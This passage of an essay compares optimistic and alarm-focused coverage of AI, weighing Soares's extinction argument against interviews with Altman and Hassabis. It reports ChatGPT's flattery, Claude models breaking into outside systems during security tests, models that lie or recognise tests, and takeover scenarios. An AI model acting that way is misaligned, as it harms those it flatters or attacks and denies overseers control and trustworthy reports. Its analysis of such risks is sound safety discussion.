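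DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs is trying to speed up the remaining steps. Its software designs a compound, predicts how strongly it will attach to the target protein, and checks it against the roughly 20,000 other proteins in the human body to avoid side effects. Hassabis said the company had 18 or 19 drug programs. He also said that a drug takes ten years to develop on average and that only about 10% get through clinical trials. At that rate, 19 drugs entering trials would yield about two medicines, so the number of new medicines depends heavily on whether Isomorphic's candidates fail less often than other companies'.

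Altman promised more, telling Abram that by 2035 AI should help to cure or at least treat a significant number of today's diseases. When she asked how, he imagined telling a future model, GPT-8, to cure a particular cancer. It would read everything available, request nine experiments from a lab technician, study the results and propose a molecule for tests in mice and then people. Most of the time would go to the experiments and tests, which the model can't do itself. Hassabis said developing a drug takes ten years on average, and at that pace a drug that reaches patients in 2035 would have had to enter development in about 2025. Altman's forecast therefore depends on AI shortening testing as well as discovery, or finding drugs that rarely fail.

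Altman also made a nearer-term forecast about scientific discovery. Abram relayed a question from Patrick Collison, who wanted to know when a large language model would make a significant scientific discovery, excluding mathematics and specialized systems like AlphaFold. Altman bet that by late 2027 most people would agree that AI had driven a significant new discovery. He used mathematics to explain how far AI still had to go, although Collison had excluded it. He said AI could solve problems that take a great mathematician an hour and a half, while a significant new theorem might take a thousand hours.

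On Collison's terms, neither a new theorem, however impressive, nor AlphaFold would win the bet. The bet remains open because the deadline is about a year away. Altman also made it hard to score by saying that a lot depends on what counts as significant, and that some people might see such a discovery in early 2026 and others not until late 2027.

Leaving out mathematics makes the test harder in one respect. Altman told Abram that for much of science, thinking harder about existing data won't be enough, and people will have to build new instruments and run new experiments, which takes time. Collison's distinction between general and specialized systems may also be unclear in practice. Hassabis described AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind coding system, to Abram as a combination of genetic algorithms with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. If a hybrid like that led to a discovery in chemistry, people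 could reasonably disagree about whether it counted.

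## How does it differ from alignment-focused coverage of AI?

AI is one of many subjects Abram covers, while the YouTube channel AI in Context covers little except advanced AI and its dangers. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, launched the channel in 2025 with Aric Floyd as host. Its first long video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, dramatizes AI 2027, a forecast, written as a story, in which humanity might go extinct. The second is about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler".

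The team expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million and the second had 2.7 million, according to Chana Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*. They have since passed 10 million and 3 million. Abram's channel has about 260 times as many views as the two combined, but her total includes short clips, and few of her recent videos are about AI. Messinger's team had planned something like a Vox explainer, the form in which Abram learned her trade, but made something closer to cinema because their producer came from film and Floyd used to act.

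After two videos, the team felt they hadn't stated their main message directly, so they made a third that sets out a full argument for fearing loss of control over AI. It adapts *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours. He also talked to a member of Congress, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hold a range of views on the book. 80,000 Hours disagrees with parts of the book, and the video covers those disagreements.

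In her Altman interview, Abram talked for only a sentence or two about an AI that over-accomplishes its task. AI in Context made a full video about the same kind of worry. But the average viewer watched 29% of the channel's first video, or a little under ten minutes, which is enough to get caught up in a story but perhaps not enough to follow an argument with several steps.

### Why Soares expects the worst

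Soares set out those steps in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. He said that building superhuman AI anytime soon, with anything like today's methods and understanding, would be "a death sentence".

Soares starts from how developers make these systems. They write a training process that adjusts an enormous network until it does well on huge amounts of data, but nobody writes the resulting network or fully understands it. He calls this growing an AI rather than crafting it. When the AI does something its makers dislike, they can't look through the code for the faulty line.

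Second, he argues that training can produce the right behavior for the wrong reasons. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat well but leads people with modern technology to make Oreos. Small differences between what a creature wants and what its training rewarded can become large once it has more options. Soares expects the same of AI. He thinks a system far more capable than people, with aims that don't include them, would use the world's resources for those aims and kill everyone as a side effect.

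Greenberg objected that GPT-5 behaves much better than GPT-3. Soares replied that you'd see good behavior in training whether developers were succeeding or the AI had strange drives that merely overlapped with what they wanted. Good behavior therefore can't favor either theory, so he looks at the odd cases. A chatbot will correctly say that someone showing signs of psychosis should get some sleep, but then encourage the delusion in an actual conversation.

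This is a good argument, but it doesn't fully support Soares's conclusion. If developers are learning to control their models, the odd cases should become rarer and milder with each generation, so the trend is at least some evidence of whether they are. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect, because developers can inspect a model and retrain it, while evolution involved no such inspection. How reassuring this is depends on how well developers can inspect their models.

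A viewer can doubt Soares's confidence and still find his argument alarming. Suppose it has four steps: people build superhuman AI soon, it ends up with aims they didn't intend, they fail to stop it, and it kills them. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of disaster is 41%. If each is 50% likely, the chance is about 6%, still six times the 1% that Abram offered Altman as an illustration.

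Abram's viewers and Greenberg's listeners also heard very different accounts of ChatGPT's flattery. Altman presented it to Abram as a mistake OpenAI had learned from. Soares told Clearer Thinking that OpenAI couldn't reduce the flattery by adjusting the model's internals, so it added an instruction to stop, which largely didn't work. OpenAI did end the worst of it by going back to an earlier version, but that didn't show that anyone knew how to remove an unwanted drive.

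### Two interviews with Demis Hassabis

Patel interviewed Hassabis in early 2024, about two years before Abram did. Hassabis's views may have changed since then, but Patel's episode, *Demis Hassabis* on the Dwarkesh Podcast, is still useful for comparing how the two hosts ask questions.

Abram's viewers heard Hassabis say that reliable guardrails are an incredibly hard technical challenge. With Patel, he discussed what those guardrails might be, though he offered promising ideas rather than a plan. Patel asked what it would take to align a system smarter than a human, which he said might think in alien concepts and submit a million lines of code that no person could properly check. Hassabis suggested better tests for whether a system can deceive people or copy itself out of the lab, specialized AIs to help scientists analyze the general one, and secure simulations in which to experiment.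 He also wanted researchers to study the concepts a model forms internally.

Patel then asked what Hassabis would have to see to stop training Gemini 2, Google's next model. Hassabis imagined a system that did something its developers had explicitly forbidden and then lied about it. In that case, he said, "you would ideally pause" and find out why before continuing. "Ideally" is an important qualification, since the case for it is strongest when competition makes pausing difficult. Patel, the specialist interviewer, had asked the question that Abram didn't, but he let the answer go, much as she might have, and went on to ask why DeepMind hadn't made Gemini ten times bigger.

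Abram asked Hassabis what he hoped governments would use AI for. Patel asked whether a private company would still control superhuman AI, and Hassabis said the technology was bigger than any one company or industry and that he would like it discussed at the level of the United Nations. Patel also asked how DeepMind would stop a foreign agent from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. A thief could use them to run the model without its owner's safeguards. Hassabis felt pretty good about Google's defenses but thought labs might need to disconnect such systems from outside networks within three to five years.

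Abram was much better at explaining how the technology works. Patel and Hassabis discussed tree search and reward functions without explaining them. Abram got Hassabis to describe how AlphaZero, a game-playing system that starts with only the rules, teaches itself. It plays 100,000 games against itself, more or less at random. DeepMind trains a second version on those games, and this version plays slightly better, so it produces better games for training the third. After 16 or 17 rounds, the system is stronger than any human. Hassabis once watched this happen with chess in a single day. He could still just about compete with it at lunchtime, and by dinner it was better than the world champion.

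That story would be an excellent introduction to the worry about superintelligence, because it shows how briefly a system may stay at the human level. A newcomer would understand why someone might fear the same thing happening outside a board game. Abram instead asked about the creative discoveries such systems could make in science.

Written commentary offers a third kind of coverage. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, examines whether they keep their promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through nine complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One was that the company had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. The piece also includes the full reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility.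 Readers learn what became of a safety promise, which they would rarely learn from Abram's interviews, but they need considerable patience and some knowledge of the people involved.

### Can people learn from this mistake?

Abram's approach, like her remark to Altman about cleaning up messes, assumes that people can fix a failure after it happens. Soares and Yudkowsky argue in their book that people can't rely on this with superintelligence, because the first serious failure could leave them no chance to fix it. They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground but can't repair it once it is in space. Similarly, developers can test an AI while it is too weak to take over, but they can't be sure it will behave the same way once it is strong enough.

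A run of safe releases is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose each new generation of models carries a 1% chance of an irreversible failure. The chance of getting through nine generations safely is then 91%. If the risk were 5% each time, the chance would still be 63%. Nine safe generations are therefore only about one and a half times as likely at 1% risk as at 5%.

The best reply is that failures won't all be fatal or all come at once. Hassabis gave Abram a version of this reply when he defended releasing AI to the public gradually. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, developers should see many small failures before a catastrophic one. Soares treats odd behavior in today's models as the best available evidence about what they want, and gradual release produces more of it, but he doubts that developers could use it to fix the underlying problem.

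For the reply to work, the early failures have to resemble the later danger, and somebody has to notice them in time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides some evidence on the second condition. During security tests, the company's Claude models broke into outside systems four times. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August it found the fourth, which had happened in January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

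Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which is the kind of learning that Abram's approach predicts. But it took about seven months to notice the January incident, and such a delay matters more as models become more capable. People also disagreed about what the failures meant. According to Mowshowitz, one of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. A better test setup would fix a configuration error, but if Claude was also too willing to attack, the main problem would remain.

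Anthropic, a leading AI company, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

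This was a fairly light review of one company, Anthropic, based only on its internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Their reasoning supports both sides up to a point. Present models probably can't cause a catastrophe on their own, so there is still time to learn from them. But safety that depends on a model's limits will disappear as the model improves, and the company is working hard to improve it.

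Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges some of this. The limitations it lists include that a model's abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A sudden change would undermine the case for gradual release, because the previous model would have given little warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) deals with AI doing AI research, which is one way progress could speed up. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

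Another reply to Soares is that society can have the benefits of specialized AI without the risk he describes, because a system like AlphaFold can't make plans or resist being switched off. Specialized systems can still be misused, since software that helps design a medicine might also help design a toxin. They also can't supply everything that Abram's guests promise. The future model that Altman imagined curing a cancer, for example, would be a general system. Soares could accept this reply completely, because it means society would give up less by stopping short of superintelligence. The reply is a better argument for the slower path that Hassabis says he would have preferred than for the current race.

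### Does hope or alarm make people act?

Abram thinks people who see a good future will help build it, while AI in Context hopes people who understand the danger will work to reduce it. Neither has shown that its videos have this effect. Messinger wrote that the AI in Context team lacked good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed what viewers did. The team wanted viewers to act but wasn't sure how, though it made the next steps clearer in its third video.

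*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, offers some guidance from experiments on other subjects. It combined 248 samples, with about 27,000 participants, that compared frightening messages with milder ones or none. The frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 61st percentile. They worked better when they told people what they could do about the threat. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

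That counts against Abram's view that fear makes people give up. But a message about cancer can tell people to get screened, and there is no obvious equivalent for someone who has just learned about superintelligence. AI in Context may therefore lack a specific action to recommend, which is the part of a message that makes fear most useful.

Alarm also seems better at spreading a message than at getting people to do hard things. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 ways of motivating people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. A gloomy message raised people's willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other approach. None of the 11 made people do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several made them do less.

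Hopeful coverage has no better evidence that it moves people to act than alignment-focused coverage does. Karen McIntyre's *Solutions Journalism* (2019) compared news stories that described an effective solution to a social problem with stories that described an ineffective solution or none. Readers of the effective-solution stories felt less negative and liked the article more, but they were no more likely to act. Abram's episodes are longer, better made and usually about something exciting, so they might do more than a short article. Still, the study is close to a direct test of her theory that hope leads people to act, and it gave the theory little support.

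In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed 10,800 people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about problems like bias. This weakens the common objection that channels like AI in Context distract from immediate harms, but the experiment measured only concern, which may not lead to action.

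Even if Abram is right that hope makes people build, the benefit depends on what they build. More people working on fusion is probably good. Soares would consider it harmful if her interviews inspired talented viewers to join the race to build superintelligence, but he should be pleased if those viewers worked on the guardrails that Hassabis described instead. Abram rarely distinguishes between these two kinds of work.

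### Optimism without denial

Huang goes much further than Abram. In his July 2026 interview with Axios, he was equally dismissive of extinction and the loss of half of American jobs, and said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. He didn't want policymakers to restrict AI on the basis of scenarios that hadn't materialized. That rule is sensible for harms that people can repair afterwards, but it would rule out ever acting to prevent extinction, since nobody would be alive to act once it had happened.

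Huang also suggested that some companies raise safety concerns to get regulations that favor them. They may well do so, which is a good reason to examine their proposals closely, but their warnings can still be true.

Abram gave Huang a friendly interview but doesn't share his position. She raised the dangers of AI with Hassabis herself, as part of what she means by optimism. In her suggestion to Altman about builders who see a 1% chance of disaster, she treated catastrophe as a possibility worth explaining. On this she is closer to AI in Context than to Huang. Like the channel, she also believes that AI will change the world enormously and that ordinary people should understand it early enough to influence it.

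Soares isn't hostile to technology either. He told Clearer Thinking that AI has "all sorts of good effects" and that it would be silly to call it bad just because it has caused some harm. He and Abram could probably agree easily about AlphaFold, but they would find it much harder to agree about whether to build a general system smarter than its makers before anyone knows how to control it.
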